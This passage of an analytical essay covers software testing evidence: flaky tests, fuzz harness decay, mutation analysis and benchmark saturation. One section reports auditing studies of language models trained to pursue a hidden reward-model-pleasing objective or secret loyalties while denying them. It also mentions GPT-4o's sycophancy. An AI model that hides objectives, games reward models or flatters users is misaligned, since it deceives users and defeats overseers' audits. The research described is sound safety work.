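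These numbers show a very low yield, but not whether it was ever higher, because neither Google study compares old tests with new ones. The logs also omit some of what the tests catch. The 20,000 breakages are only those that got past the tests Google runs before developers submit their code, and a fault that a developer finds and fixes on their own computer may leave no record.

### When the test is what broke

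A failing test doesn't always mean a faulty program. In *Measuring the Cost of Regression Testing in Practice*, Labuschagne, Inozemtseva and Holmes (2017) studied 61 open-source Java projects, where 18% of test suite runs failed. To find out why, they took single failing runs that came between two passing ones and checked what the developers had changed to make the suite pass again. They also repeated each failing run three times where they could, and 120 of the 935 they repeated gave inconsistent results. Engineers call a test *flaky* if it can both pass and fail on the same code.

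That left 815 consistent failures. Developers fixed 58.7% of them by changing only the program and 19.3% by changing only the tests. In the other 22.0% they changed both, and Labuschagne and colleagues divided these cases according to the proportion of lines changed in each. They concluded that 74% of the consistent failures revealed real bugs and 26% came from incorrect or obsolete tests. Their division is rather arbitrary, but however the mixed cases were divided, the share of real bugs would lie between 59% and 81%.

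One of the broken tests tried to delete a user by giving their email address in capitals, while the database held it in lower case. The program was fine, but the test failed when the project ran it on Postgres, which treats the two as different. It had passed on MySQL, which ignores case by default.

Flaky tests seem to be a much bigger problem in larger systems. In slides about its test results, Google attributed 84% of changes from pass to fail to flaky tests. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 13% of failing runs in the Java projects, because Google counted individual tests and three repetitions give only a lower bound on flakiness. *The Importance of Discerning Flaky from Fault-triggering Test Failures* (2023) found an average of 250 flaky tests per build across 10,000 builds (compiled versions) of Chromium, the project behind Google's browser. About a quarter of the builds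 also had a test that revealed a real fault.

In 82% of the Chromium builds with a real fault, at least one of the tests that revealed it had been flaky in an earlier build. Existing methods for spotting flaky tests dismissed 76% of the failures that real faults had caused. A test that has raised many false alarms can therefore still detect real faults, but lose its value because developers ignore its failures.

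### Eight years of fuzzing

Researchers cannot tell from a log of passes and failures whether a test stopped finding faults because none are left or because it no longer reaches them. They also need to know what code the test executes. Görz, Schilling and colleagues had this information for Google's OSS-Fuzz service in *An Empirical Study of Fuzz Harness Degradation* (2026). They studied *fuzz harnesses*, the small programs that pass a fuzzer's inputs to the code under test. Developers usually write a harness by hand, and if the program changes, the harness may no longer suit it.

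The data cover 342 C and C++ projects and 9,609 versions of their harnesses, from October 2016 to October 2024. On average, harnesses that nobody updated showed little decline in coverage or in bugs found, although Görz and colleagues had expected both to fall. Mean and median coverage stayed almost level, with a small but statistically significant decline over roughly the first 36 weeks. After an initial burst, the number of bugs found per changed line of code was also stable over time and as the amount of changed code grew.

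Some losses were much larger than the average. About 5% of fuzz targets, the individual entry points within a harness, lost more than five percentage points of coverage within six months of their last update, and the share rose over longer periods. Other harnesses gained coverage without being updated. In some of these projects, developers had fixed a bug that had kept the fuzzer from getting further.

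Görz and colleagues compared the week before and the week after about 6,200 harness updates. The bug-finding rate rose by an estimated 0.01 bugs per changed line, mostly in harnesses that had been finding almost nothing, while coverage barely changed. This is some of the best evidence for Beizer's claim about methods, because it suggests that the old harnesses were missing bugs that modified ones could find. It also shows that coverage is an incomplete measure of sensitivity, since a harness can execute a line many times without triggering the fault in it.

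Görz and colleagues report a strong correlation between how often projects updated their harnesses and how many bugs they found. That result deserves less weight because they divided both the number of updates and the number of bugs by the number of changed lines. Projects with little changed code would tend to score high on both measures even if updates had no effect.

They also examined 322 cases, most of them large drops in coverage, to find the causes. In 71 cases, developers had added or changed code. In 23 of these, the change only made the compiler count code it had previously left out, so the percentage fell although the testing was no worse. In 27 cases, some fuzz targets had stopped building. Most of the other cases involved measurement errors, very small collections of saved inputs, or outside libraries that had been included in the calculation. For example, the reported coverage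 of one 255-line project fell sharply when the report began to include 42,000 lines of outside code.

The tests of open62541, a network program, are an example of real decay. Its developers changed the program to stop processing early when it received a certain type of message. Many of the fuzzer's saved inputs contained such a message before the part that had made them worth saving, so they still ran but no longer reached the interesting code.

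The worst case involved curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. At the end of 2022, the encryption library OpenSSL stopped building in curl's fuzzing set-up, and the fuzz targets that needed it disappeared. The other targets kept running, so the system did not report a failed build. Curl's fuzzing was ineffective for around a year, during which a lack of new bugs would have looked like good news, before its developers solved the problem in early 2024.

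Two features of the study limit what it shows about decay. Görz and colleagues excluded harnesses that had stopped building altogether, reasoning that counting them as zero coverage would bias the results and that developers easily notice such failures. That exclusion is sensible for studying gradual decline, but it removes the most complete form of breakage. Daily coverage reports were missing 18% of the time, mostly because of broken builds. A harness version also leaves the data when developers update it. If they tend to update versions that are doing badly, the remaining ones will look healthier than a typical neglected harness.

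The other limit, which matters more for AI, is that evidence that an old harness continues to find bugs does not show that a fixed set of old inputs would. A harness only connects the fuzzer to the program, and the fuzzer keeps generating new inputs, which can adapt when the program changes. The saved prompts that a team reruns on each new language model are more like Ericsson's suite.

### Do bugs become resistant?

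Some testers think Beizer's comparison with pesticide is misleading. *Is there a Pesticide paradox in testing?* points out that the original paradox in agriculture is that spraying can increase the number of pests, for example by upsetting the balance between them and their predators. Rerunning a test doesn't add bugs to the program. Bugs also don't evolve resistance, since they have no offspring and don't change in response to tests. The blog's author accepts that repeated tests usually find fewer bugs, but thinks this is not a paradox because developers fix the bugs, much as someone who is asked the same question repeatedly will probably end up giving the right answer.

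This is a fair criticism of the name, but Beizer's claim doesn't depend on the survivors reproducing. Spraying a field raises the share of resistant insects even before any breed, and fixing the easily triggered faults first likewise raises the share of faults that are hard to trigger.

Developers can also produce something closer to resistance. The blog quotes Rex Black, a writer on testing, who explains that developers learn to avoid the mistakes that a fixed set of tests would catch. Even without learning, developers who run the tests before submitting their code will fix the new faults that the tests detect and submit the ones that the tests miss. New faults would keep entering the product, but the tests would miss more and more of them.

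Another objection is that a regression test that never fails may still be doing its job. In *The Art of Testing Less without Sacrificing Quality*, Herzig, Greiler and colleagues (2015) describe Microsoft's slow tests of whole systems as a kind of insurance, and they designed a tool that skips a test when running it would cost more than the expected cost of missing a fault. At Microsoft, a minute of machine time cost about $0.03, and an undetected fault cost about $4.20 per hour for each developer it affected. Suppose a test takes ten minutes and missing a fault would hold up 1,000 developers for ten hours. Running the test would cost $0.30 and missing the fault would cost $42,000, so ignoring false alarms, the test is worth running if it has more than a one in 140,000 chance of finding the fault.

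Nobody can estimate a chance that small from the test's own record. The tool divides the number of faults a test has found by the number of times it has run, so a test that has never found a fault gets a value of zero, even after as few as 50 runs. The 3/n rule from the previous section would still allow such a test a 6% chance of finding a fault on its next run. Herzig and colleagues dealt with this by requiring every test to run at least once on every code change before release, whatever its record, so that skipping a test could delay the discovery of a fault but not prevent it.

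They checked the tool by replaying old test records from three products. For Windows, it would have skipped 40.6% of test runs and delayed the discovery of only 0.2% of faults. For Office, it would have skipped 34.9% of runs and delayed the discovery of 8.7% of faults. For the business software Dynamics, those figures were about half and 13.4%. So a test's past yield predicted its future yield very well in Windows but fairly poorly in Dynamics.

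Other studies disagree about how often real faults show up in tests with a clean record. *Discerning Legitimate Failures From False Alerts* (2021) found that in Chromium, real failures generally came from tests that had not failed or flaked before. But *Test Prioritization in Continuous Integration Environments* (2018) found that 57% to 97% of regression faults, depending on the project, appeared in tests that had failed before. Even then, a team that kept only those tests would miss 3% to 43% of the faults. An engineer interviewed for *Exploring the Integration of Large Language Models in Industrial Test Maintenance Processes* (2024) described a team that missed a fault in this way after removing a test.

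None of this contradicts Beizer, whose claim concerns the bugs that a method leaves behind. A regression test can be excellent at catching the return of one fault and useless for finding others. Tests that developers write after a bug tend to be this narrow. *Understanding Bug-Reproducing Tests* (Hora and Fraser, 2026) identified 642 of them in popular Python projects and found that 95% reproduce a single bug. They were much like other tests in length, complexity and number of checks. Hora and Fraser studied the code of these tests, not their later results, so it remains unclear whether these tests catch more or fewer new faults than others do.

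### What the older methods left behind

If older methods leave bugs behind, a new method should find many of them quickly. AI tools provided a rough test of this in 2026. Clubic, a French technology site, reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026) that the number of flaws recorded that year had passed 100,000 by mid-November. The security firm VulnCheck attributed most of the increase to AI. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October alone, more than in any earlier full year, according to *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (October 2026) by Krebs on Security. Microsoft attributed the volume to language models.

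New code can't easily explain a jump of that size at Microsoft, where October fixes came at more than twelve times the average monthly rate of any earlier year. For recent changes to account for most of those fixes, developers would need to have started adding flaws at many times the old rate, or testers would need to have found a far larger share of the new flaws while overlooking the old ones. It is much more likely that a large part of the flaws had been in the products for some time. A single month may also include fixes for flaws found over several months.

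New code could matter more for the worldwide total. In ordinary fuzzing, new code is the main source of bugs after the first searches. Shirai and colleagues found that 36% of OSS-Fuzz projects had a bug in their first fuzzing session and 20% in their second. The figure was below 5% by the 26th session and then settled at a median of about 2%. The early bugs were mostly old ones. Görz and colleagues cite an earlier study by Zhu and Böhme, which found that about 77% of the new bugs OSS-Fuzz discovered after its initial burst came from recent code changes. Developers also produced a lot of code with AI in 2026, and the count of recorded flaws does not separate old faults from new ones.

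Older methods may have been able to find even an old flaw. Much software has never been searched thoroughly by any method, and the first OSS-Fuzz sessions suggest that a conventional fuzzer would have found many flaws in it. AI may have made searching take so little effort that people examined this code for the first time. Extra searching is a less convincing explanation for new finds in code that fuzzers had already searched for years, because the effort needed to find each further bug rises exponentially. Such finds would be better evidence that AI detects kinds of fault that fuzzers miss.

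The flaws do not appear to be mostly trivial. VulnCheck found that the share exploited by attackers stayed near 1.4% while the total more than doubled, so the number of exploited flaws must have roughly doubled too. If AI had mainly added harmless flaws, the share should have fallen. However, attackers also have AI tools and may now exploit flaws they would once have ignored.

To measure the residue properly, researchers would need to know when each flaw entered the code and which tests had run on that code since. A flaw that survived for ten years would be evidence for Beizer's subtler bugs if the code had been heavily fuzzed throughout, but not if it survived because nobody had tested the program.

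## Can planted faults show what a test suite misses?

Testers sometimes plant faults because a clean test log doesn't show how many faults a suite has missed. If they plant 50 and the suite detects 40, its sensitivity to those faults is 80%, even if it has found few real failures lately.

Testers usually plant faults through *mutation analysis*, which DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward introduced in *Hints on Test Data Selection* (1978). A tool makes many copies of a program and puts one small fault in each. It might turn a plus sign into a minus sign, replace one variable with another or delete a statement. Each copy is a *mutant*, and each rule for changing the program is a *mutation operator*. The tool then runs the test suite on every mutant. If a test that passes on the original program fails on a mutant, the suite has detected that mutant. Testers then look at the mutants that survived and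 write new tests to detect them.

Suppose a website admits people when `age >= 18`, and its tests try the ages 10 and 30. Both tests pass. Together they cover both outcomes of the rule, so a coverage report would show no gap. The table shows how four mutants behave.

| Rule | Age 10 | Age 30 | Age 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| `age >= 18` (original) | refuse | admit | admit |
| `age > 18` | refuse | admit | refuse |
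| `age < 18` | admit | refuse | refuse |
| `age == 18` | refuse | refuse | admit |
| always admit | admit | admit | admit |

The tests at 10 and 30 detect three of the four planted faults. They miss `age > 18`, which changes the answer only for people who are exactly 18. A test at 18 detects it, and would also reveal the same mistake if a developer made it by accident.

To detect a mutant, a test has to run the changed code, the change has to affect what the program computes, and the test has to check a result that shows the difference. Coverage measures only whether the code ran. If a test entered the age 18 but never checked whether the website let the person in, coverage would be the same as with the check, but the mutant would survive. Mutation analysis therefore evaluates both a test suite's inputs and its checks on the results.

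But mutation testing compares each mutant with the original program, which may itself be wrong. *Fault-Based Testing* (2007), a textbook chapter, uses a short program that converts the line endings of text files. One mutant lacked a statement that resets a flag, and the chapter's authors expected a file with mixed line endings to expose it. The original failed on that file in the same way, so the two outputs matched. One of the authors had been using the program regularly and believed it was correct. Checking the output against the right answer would have revealed the fault.

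### Calculating a mutation score

The *mutation score* is the share of detectable mutants that a suite detects. Some mutants behave like the original on every input, so no test can detect them. Testers leave these *equivalent mutants* out of the calculation. If a tool makes 100 mutants, 10 are equivalent and the suite detects 72, the score is 72/(100 − 10), or 80%. Each of the other 18 mutants points to a missing test.

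The line-ending program has an equivalent mutant. The original stores characters one at a time and stops with an error when the number stored is at or above a limit. The mutant stops only when the number equals the limit. Since the number rises by one each time, it must reach the limit before it can exceed it, so the two programs always behave alike. A person can work this out, but no algorithm can decide for every pair of programs whether they are equivalent. Testers therefore have to judge some survivors by hand, and their mistakes change the score. If they wrongly dismissed five of the 18 survivors as equivalent, the score would rise to 72/85, about 85%, and nobody would write tests for those five.

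Easy mutants can distort the score much more. In the table, `age < 18` is wrong for every age, so any test that checks the answer detects it. It is *redundant* because any suite that detects `age > 18` also detects it. If ages are whole numbers, `age >= 19` would also be redundant, since it behaves the same as `age > 18`. In *Mutation Testing Advances*, Papadakis, Kintis and colleagues (2017) warn that redundant mutants inflate the score and make it hard to interpret. In a project description, the software researcher Birgitta Lindström cites findings that at least 90% of mutants, and sometimes as many as 99%, are redundant.

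Suppose 70 of the 90 detectable mutants in the example are so easy that almost any test detects them. A suite that detected all 70 and two of the other 20 would score 80% but catch only 10% of the harder ones. Adding 100 more easy mutants would raise its score to 172/190, about 91%, with no new tests. *Less is more*, a post on the blog of the widely used mutation tool Pitest, warns that people can raise the score just by switching on more mutation operators, and recommends not tracking the score.

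### What would follow if the assumptions were true

Planted faults are useful only if they reveal something about real ones. Mutation analysis relies on two assumptions that go back to DeMillo and colleagues. The *competent programmer hypothesis* is that programmers write correct or nearly correct programs. The *coupling effect* is that tests that detect simple faults also detect complex ones.

In *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*, Budd, DeMillo and colleagues (1980) set out what a tester could conclude if these assumptions held. Let P be a program and Φ the set of programs close to it. By the competent programmer hypothesis, either P or some program in Φ is correct. Suppose that P gives the right answer on every test, and that for every program in Φ that behaves differently from P, at least one test shows the difference. If P were wrong, Φ would contain a correct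 program Q, and P and Q would give different answers on some test. But both answers would have to be right, because Q is correct and P passed every test. The answers therefore can't differ, so P must be correct.

This conclusion is much stronger than the 3/n rule allows, because a limited number of passes would prove the program right on every input. The extra strength comes entirely from assuming that the correct program is in Φ.

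Φ is usually far too large to check. The coupling effect lets testers check only the mutants in Φ with one simple change and trust that the same tests rule out the rest. Budd and colleagues proved that this works for certain *decision tables*, simple programs whose rules each require some conditions to be true, require others to be false, and ignore the rest. A table with 20 conditions and ten rules has 200 entries with at most two mutants each, so 400 tests are enough. Trying every combination of conditions would take more than a million tests.

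The proof requires every rule to lead to a different set of actions. When Budd and colleagues dropped this requirement, they found eight tests that detected every mutant of a table with four conditions. A second four-condition table gave the same results on those tests but treated another input differently. So the coupling effect does not always hold, even for very simple programs, and researchers have to check how often it holds in real ones.

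### How close to correct are real programs?

The evidence on the competent programmer hypothesis is mixed. *A new perspective on the competent programmer hypothesis* (Stein, Herbold and colleagues, 2021) describes two early studies, each of one project's faults. One classed about 20% of the faults as simple, and the other about 85%. A later study of over 4,000 open-source projects found that most bug fixes changed more code than a typical mutation operator does. Stein and colleagues think that study may have overestimated the differences, partly because developers often mix unrelated changes into a fix. They add that about 40% of the issues labelled as bugs are requests for improvements or other changes.

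In a more direct test, they tried to recreate real bugs by mutation. For each corrected file from five Java projects, they searched for a sequence of mutations that would turn it back into its faulty version. With Pitest's 11 default operators, they fully recreated only 14 of 471 faulty files and made no progress on 320. After they added five more flexible operators, they recreated 27 and made no progress on 97.

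The main obstacle was that many faulty files contained a method call that the corrected file did not. A mutation tool would have to guess which call to insert, and where, from an almost unlimited number of possibilities. Whole blocks of code posed a similar problem. The mistakes were often fairly small, however. Stein and colleagues estimated that, with the right operators, four or fewer mutations would recreate 40% of the faults and 20 or fewer would recreate 80%.

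They concluded that the hypothesis seems to be true, but that standard operators don't produce realistic bugs. The second conclusion is better supported. The estimate assumes that the search had typically found about half of the changes needed, and it is debatable whether a program 20 changes away from correct is "nearly correct". In any case, the proof by Budd and colleagues requires the correct program to be among the alternatives that the tests rule out. If real faults usually involve changes that no operator can make, detecting every mutant doesn't prove that the program is correct.

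### Do tests that detect mutants also detect real faults?

Mutants could be useful even if they were unlike real faults, as long as the same tests detected both. Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014) studied this in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, using 230,000 mutants and 357 real faults that developers had fixed in five Java programs. For each fault, they compared the test suite with and without a test that revealed it. If that test also detected mutants that the rest of the suite missed, they counted the fault as coupled to those mutants.

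By this measure, 73% of the faults were coupled to at least one mutant, but often only weakly. When the test ran no new lines of code, it detected only two extra mutants on average, and in 40% of such cases it detected none. The experiment supports a weaker claim than the coupling effect, namely that a test which reveals a real fault usually detects another mutant as well. A tester who started from the surviving mutant might have written a different test that detected the mutant but missed the fault.

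The other 95 faults were not coupled to any mutant. Just and colleagues thought better operators could cover 32 of them, but they saw no suitable operator for the remaining 63, more than a sixth of all the faults. In 37 of these, the programmer had used a wrong algorithm. In another, the program tested whether either of two numbers was zero by checking whether their product was zero. This is correct in ordinary arithmetic, but a computer can round the product of two very small numbers to zero. A tool that makes small changes to the corrected line is unlikely to produce this mistake.

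Just and colleagues also generated 35,141 test suites automatically. For 182 of the 194 faults they could study this way, the suites that detected the fault had significantly higher mutation scores than those that missed it, even when the researchers counted only mutants in code that both suites ran.

That comparison controlled for coverage but not for the number of tests. A larger suite will usually detect more mutants and more real faults, so the two could rise together even if they were otherwise only weakly related. Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018) examined this in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?*, using 231 faults in Java programs and 68 in C programs. They drew thousands of random suites from large pools of tests. When the suites varied in size, most correlations between mutation score and fault detection were between 0.35 and 0.75, where 0 means no linear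 relationship and 1 a perfect one. When all the suites were the same size, the correlations fell to between about 0.05 and 0.20.

The suites with the highest scores were still better at detecting faults. Papadakis and colleagues compared the top 10% of suites with random suites of the same size. On average, the top suites were 11 percentage points more likely to detect a fault in the Java programs and 46 points more likely in the C programs. But they were not significantly better at detecting 93 of the Java faults and nine of the C faults.

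These results are consistent because only about 1% of the mutants behaved much like the real fault, meaning that roughly the same tests detected both. For half of the faults, at least one mutant was a very close match. The mutation score combines these few relevant mutants with many irrelevant ones, so a suite can raise its score without becoming more likely to detect the fault. At the highest scores, a suite misses few mutants, so it has probably detected the relevant ones too.

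Holding test suite size constant may understate the practical value of mutation analysis, because testers respond to surviving mutants by adding tests. But it is the right comparison for interpreting the score itself. A suite that scores 80% does not have an 80% chance of detecting the next real fault, and the difference between 75% and 80% may mean very little. The list of surviving mutants is more useful than the score, because a tester can judge whether each one reveals an important gap in the tests.

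Both studies used only faults that developers had already found and could reproduce with a test. Beizer's claim is about the faults that remain after testing, which neither data set could include. If the remaining faults are more often wrong algorithms or rounding errors than slips in a single line, fewer than 73% of them will be coupled to mutants.

### How Google and Meta use mutants

Large companies have mostly given up trying to detect every mutant. *An Industrial Application of Mutation Testing*, which describes experience at Google, concludes that doing so is "neither practical nor desirable". Many surviving mutants are unproductive because a test that detected them would add nothing of value.

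Google instead shows developers a few surviving mutants during code review, when colleagues check a change before it enters the product. Its tool mutates only the changed code, shows at most one mutant per line and skips code where a fault would rarely matter, such as logging statements. Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues (2021) reported in *Practical Mutation Testing at Scale* that more than 24,000 developers had used it. In *Does Mutation Testing Improve Testing Practices?* (2021), the same researchers examined past changes that had introduced serious bugs. In about 70% of cases, the tool would have shown the developer a surviving mutant coupled to the bug, though the developer might still have ignored it. That share is close to the 73% that Just and colleagues found.

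*Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Gulati and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that uses a language model to plant faults of a chosen kind. The tool starts from a plain-language description of something engineers are worried about, such as a leak of private data. The model writes mutants, which are versions of the code with faults of that kind, and then writes tests to detect them. From 10,795 classes (units of code) in Meta's Android software, the tool produced 9,095 mutants and 571 new tests. Engineers accepted 73% of the tests they reviewed, but judged only 36% relevant to privacy.

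The Meta tool also uses a language model to detect equivalent mutants. On its own, the model found 47% of them, and 79% of the mutants it labeled equivalent were. Simple preprocessing of the code raised both figures to about 95%. Language models can also make the kind of change that the fixed operators in the study by Stein and colleagues could not, such as inserting a plausible but wrong method call. This makes mutants more realistic, but at Meta an engineer still has to specify a concern before the tool generates them.

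### Wrong solutions as mutants

Testing a coding benchmark's grader requires a slightly different kind of mutant. In SWE-bench Verified, a model writes patches for 500 problems from real software projects, and a set of tests checks whether each patch is correct. Researchers can find out whether those tests are strict enough by planting wrong patches and seeing which ones pass.

*SWE-ABS* (2026) strengthened the tests for about half of the 500 problems in two steps. It first added tests for relevant code that the existing tests did not reach. It then had a language model write plausible but wrong patches, and added tests to reject the ones that passed. The new tests rejected about a fifth of the patches that had previously passed, and the leading system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

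This is a more direct check of the coupling effect than a mutation score. The researchers wrote the new tests partly to catch artificial mistakes, and the tests then rejected patches that real systems had submitted as their best attempts. However, a drop in scores doesn't prove that all the rejected patches were wrong. Many problems have several correct solutions, and a new test might require a detail of the developers' own fix that the problem didn't specify. Overly strict tests lower scores just as more sensitive ones do, so somebody has to examine a sample of the rejected patches to tell which is happening.

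### Hidden behaviours in language models

Researchers can train a fault into a language model, even though its behaviour does not come from lines of code that a tool could mutate. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) gave a model the hidden objective of pleasing *reward models*, which score answers during training. They trained it on invented documents about flaws in reward models, including a supposed preference for recipes that contain chocolate, and then trained it to exploit some of these flaws. The model also exploited flaws it had only read about, which suggests that it had learned a general objective and not just a list of habits.

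Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what the researchers had planted. Three teams, which had access to the model's internal parameters and training data, found the objective. Their methods included searching the data and analysing the model's internal activity. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and read its answers, and it did not find the objective.

The experiment shows that searchers can find an objective they were not told about, but one model and four teams are too few to give a reliable detection rate. The successful teams also benefited from training data that contained documents describing the reward models' supposed flaws in detail. If a model developed a bad objective by accident, its training data might contain no such documents.

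*AuditBench* (2026) uses many more planted faults. It consists of 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to admit it when asked. The behaviours include excessive deference to the user, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country. An AI agent investigates each model with different sets of tools, and researchers record how often the agent identifies the behaviour.

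The agent's success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. It did better with models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it than with those that had learned from examples of it. The behaviour was even harder to find when models had been trained more effectively not to confess. Some tools worked well in separate tests but did not help the agent in a full investigation. A detection rate on planted behaviours therefore partly measures how the researchers planted them, and can't be applied to faults that arise in other ways.

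### From planted faults to real ones

If planted faults were as easy to find as real ones, testers could use them to estimate how many real faults remain. Suppose they plant 50 faults, and testing finds 40 of these along with 24 real ones. The tests found 80% of the planted faults, so the 24 should be about 80% of the real faults. That would make 30 real faults, with six still in the program. But if the tests are only half as sensitive to real faults, the 24 are 40% of them, which would make 60, with 36 still in the program. The test results are the same in both cases. *Fault-Based Testing* describes this method as better than a guess but warns against putting much confidence in it.

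Planted faults can also be harder to find than real ones. Andrews, Briand and Labiche (2005), in *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?*, found that automatically generated mutants were similar to real faults, but faults planted by hand seemed harder to detect. Their real faults all came from one C program of about 6,000 lines. Just and colleagues note that other researchers repeated the study on the same program with a different mutation tool and found only a weak correlation between mutation scores and the detection of real faults.

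In language models, planted faults could lead researchers to underestimate or overestimate what a test suite misses. Training a model to have one odd behaviour may leave traces that make the behaviour easier to find than a fault that developed gradually in ordinary training. But planted faults may also be harder to find, because researchers usually train the models to hide them, while many natural faults, such as GPT-4o's sycophancy, are obvious to users.

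Planting faults might not have helped OpenAI to catch the sycophancy before release, because anyone who had thought to plant sycophancy could have written an evaluation for it directly. A blind exercise like the one by Marks and colleagues partly avoids this problem, because only the organisers need to think of the fault. If the investigators find it without being told what to look for, that is some evidence that they could find other faults they had not thought of. But the organisers can plant only faults they can imagine and train into a model, and the faults that matter most may be ones nobody has imagined.

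## When does a benchmark stop separating the best models?

A benchmark can be useful for comparing models even if nobody knows which faults it misses, as long as better models tend to score higher. It stops being useful for this when the best models all score about the same. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied how often this has happened among 60 text-based benchmarks for language models.

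Akhtar and Reuel (2026) distinguish *saturation*, in which the top models are statistically tied near the highest score that seems attainable, from *stagnation*, in which they are tied well below that ceiling and a new kind of model may pull ahead later. Their slides for *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* give the first version of the reasoning test ARC-AGI as an example of stagnation.

On some recent coding tests, models tie at scores far below the maximum. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) tested seven models on 100 difficult programming tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra scored 63.7%, a difference that was not statistically significant. But on 80 of the tasks, no model earned full credit in all five of its runs, so a better model would have plenty of room to score higher.

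### An index of saturation

Akhtar and colleagues measure saturation by comparing the gap between the best and fifth-best scores, s₁ and s₅, with the gap that chance could produce. They estimate the standard error of the gap as

SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / m],

where m is the effective number of questions. They then divide the gap by this error to get R = (s₁ − s₅)/SE, and define the index as exp(−R²). The index is 1 if the first and fifth models tie exactly, and it falls towards zero as the gap grows. They call saturation "high" from 0.7 and "very high" from 0.9.

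Akhtar and colleagues set m to √n rather than the more obvious n, the number of questions in the benchmark. Their benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and they thought that setting m = n would make the largest ones look artificially unsaturated.

The choice of m changes the index a lot. Suppose the best model scores 95% and the fifth-best 93% on 10,000 questions. The table shows the index for the three values of m that Akhtar and colleagues tried.

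| Effective number of questions | Standard error of the gap | Index | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.6 points | 0.996 | Very high |
| 100 (√n) | 3.4 points | 0.70 | High |
| 10,000 (n) | 0.34 points | Almost zero | Very low |

On a 10,000-question benchmark, a two-point gap between models is well within the noise if the sample size is taken to be √n, or 100. The same gap is six standard errors if all 10,000 questions are counted, which is too large to call the models tied.

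This explains why changing m in their sensitivity analysis put most benchmarks in a different category but barely changed their ranking from least to most saturated. Changing m moves nearly all the benchmarks in the same direction. When m was changed from √n to n, the old and new rankings of the 60 benchmarks had a rank correlation of 0.92, but only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category. With m = 1, the correlation was 0.88 and 23% kept their category. Comparing the best model with the third-best instead of the fifth-best also gave a correlation of 0.92, and 48% kept their category.

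In the study, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation, including 14 with very high saturation. Given the sensitivity analysis, the index is more reliable for ranking benchmarks by saturation than for counting how many are saturated.

The best value of m is debatable. A score on 10,000 questions is more precise than a score on 100, which favours n. The formula also treats the two scores as independent, although both models answer the same questions. If the models tend to fail the same questions, the formula overstates the noise.

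But chance in the choice of questions is only one source of error. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety, reports that GPT-5.4 scored 50.5% on a coding benchmark when it worked through a plain command line and 54.7% when it used OpenAI's own coding tool. OpenAI had reported 57.7%. Adding questions would not remove differences like these, and using √n makes a rough allowance for them.

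The cut-off of 0.7 is also fairly arbitrary. It corresponds to a gap of 0.6 standard errors, whereas under the usual 95% standard, two scores count as tied until the gap reaches 1.96. By that standard, and still using √n, any index above about 0.02 indicates a tie. Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard set of 2,500 questions, has an index of 0.22, so first and fifth place would count as tied even though they were 11.4 points apart. Akhtar and colleagues put this benchmark in the "low" category.

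The index also does not distinguish saturation from stagnation. Akhtar and colleagues treat the best score so far as the ceiling, so the top model is always at the ceiling, however low its score. MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, has an index of 0.92, and its top five models score between 98.2% and 99.2%. LiveBench, whose makers regularly update the questions, has an even higher index of 0.99, but its best models score only about 79%. Akhtar and colleagues describe LiveBench as stagnated, but their count of 29 still includes it.

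### Do private or expert-written tests last longer?

Twenty-three researchers recorded the properties of each benchmark, and Akhtar and colleagues tested which properties went with saturation.

| Property | Result |
|---|---|
| Age | 43% of benchmarks under two years old were saturated, and 55% of those over five |
| Popularity | No significant link after adjusting for age |
| Private questions | No meaningful difference |
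| Multiple choice or free answers | No meaningful difference |
| Questions built from templates | No significant difference |
| English only | More saturated, but 16 months older on average |
| Written by experts | Less saturated at similar ages |
| Number of questions | Larger benchmarks were less saturated |

The age trend was not statistically significant on its own, though age was one of the two most consistent predictors when the researchers analysed all the properties together. The study compares old and new benchmarks at a single time and doesn't follow any of them as they age. It may also understate the trend, because most benchmarks had to appear in at least five developers' reports to qualify, which could have excluded tests that saturated quickly and fell out of use.

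Akhtar and Reuel's slides list the protective effect of private test sets as a myth, but the evidence for this is weak because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. If privacy halved the rate of saturation, about one of the four would be saturated instead of two, and chance could easily produce or hide a difference that small. In any case, privacy stops developers from training on the questions, but there is no reason to expect it to stop models from getting better at answering them.

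Part of the link between benchmark size and the index comes from how the index is calculated. With scores of 95% and 93%, the index is 0.97 for a benchmark with 100 questions, 0.70 for one with 10,000 and 0.03 for one with a million. Some of the link would therefore appear even if size had no effect on how models performed.

A benchmark's size limits what it can show about good models. If one model fails 2% of questions and another fails 1%, a benchmark needs about 1,100 questions for the difference to be statistically significant at the 95% level, assuming the scores are independent. For failure rates of 0.2% and 0.1%, it needs about 11,500. One model fails twice as often as the other in both cases, but when failures are ten times rarer, detecting the difference takes about ten times as many questions.

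Apart from size, expert authorship is the only design choice that seemed to delay saturation. ARC-AGI and BIG-Bench Hard, both written by experts, remained unsaturated after years of use. The crowdsourced benchmarks were older on average, which makes the comparison less clear. Experts probably also write harder questions, and models take longer to saturate a harder test, whoever wrote it.

### SWE-bench Verified

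These 60 benchmarks show how common ties are, but a leaderboard can't show what caused them. OpenAI's audits of two coding benchmarks reveal more about the causes because its engineers read the tasks.

The original SWE-bench (2023) takes its tasks from issues that developers had already resolved in 12 open-source Python projects. The model is given the issue text and the code from before the fix, but not the tests that grade its patch. Some of these tests were unfair, so OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 tasks. In August 2024, it published the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

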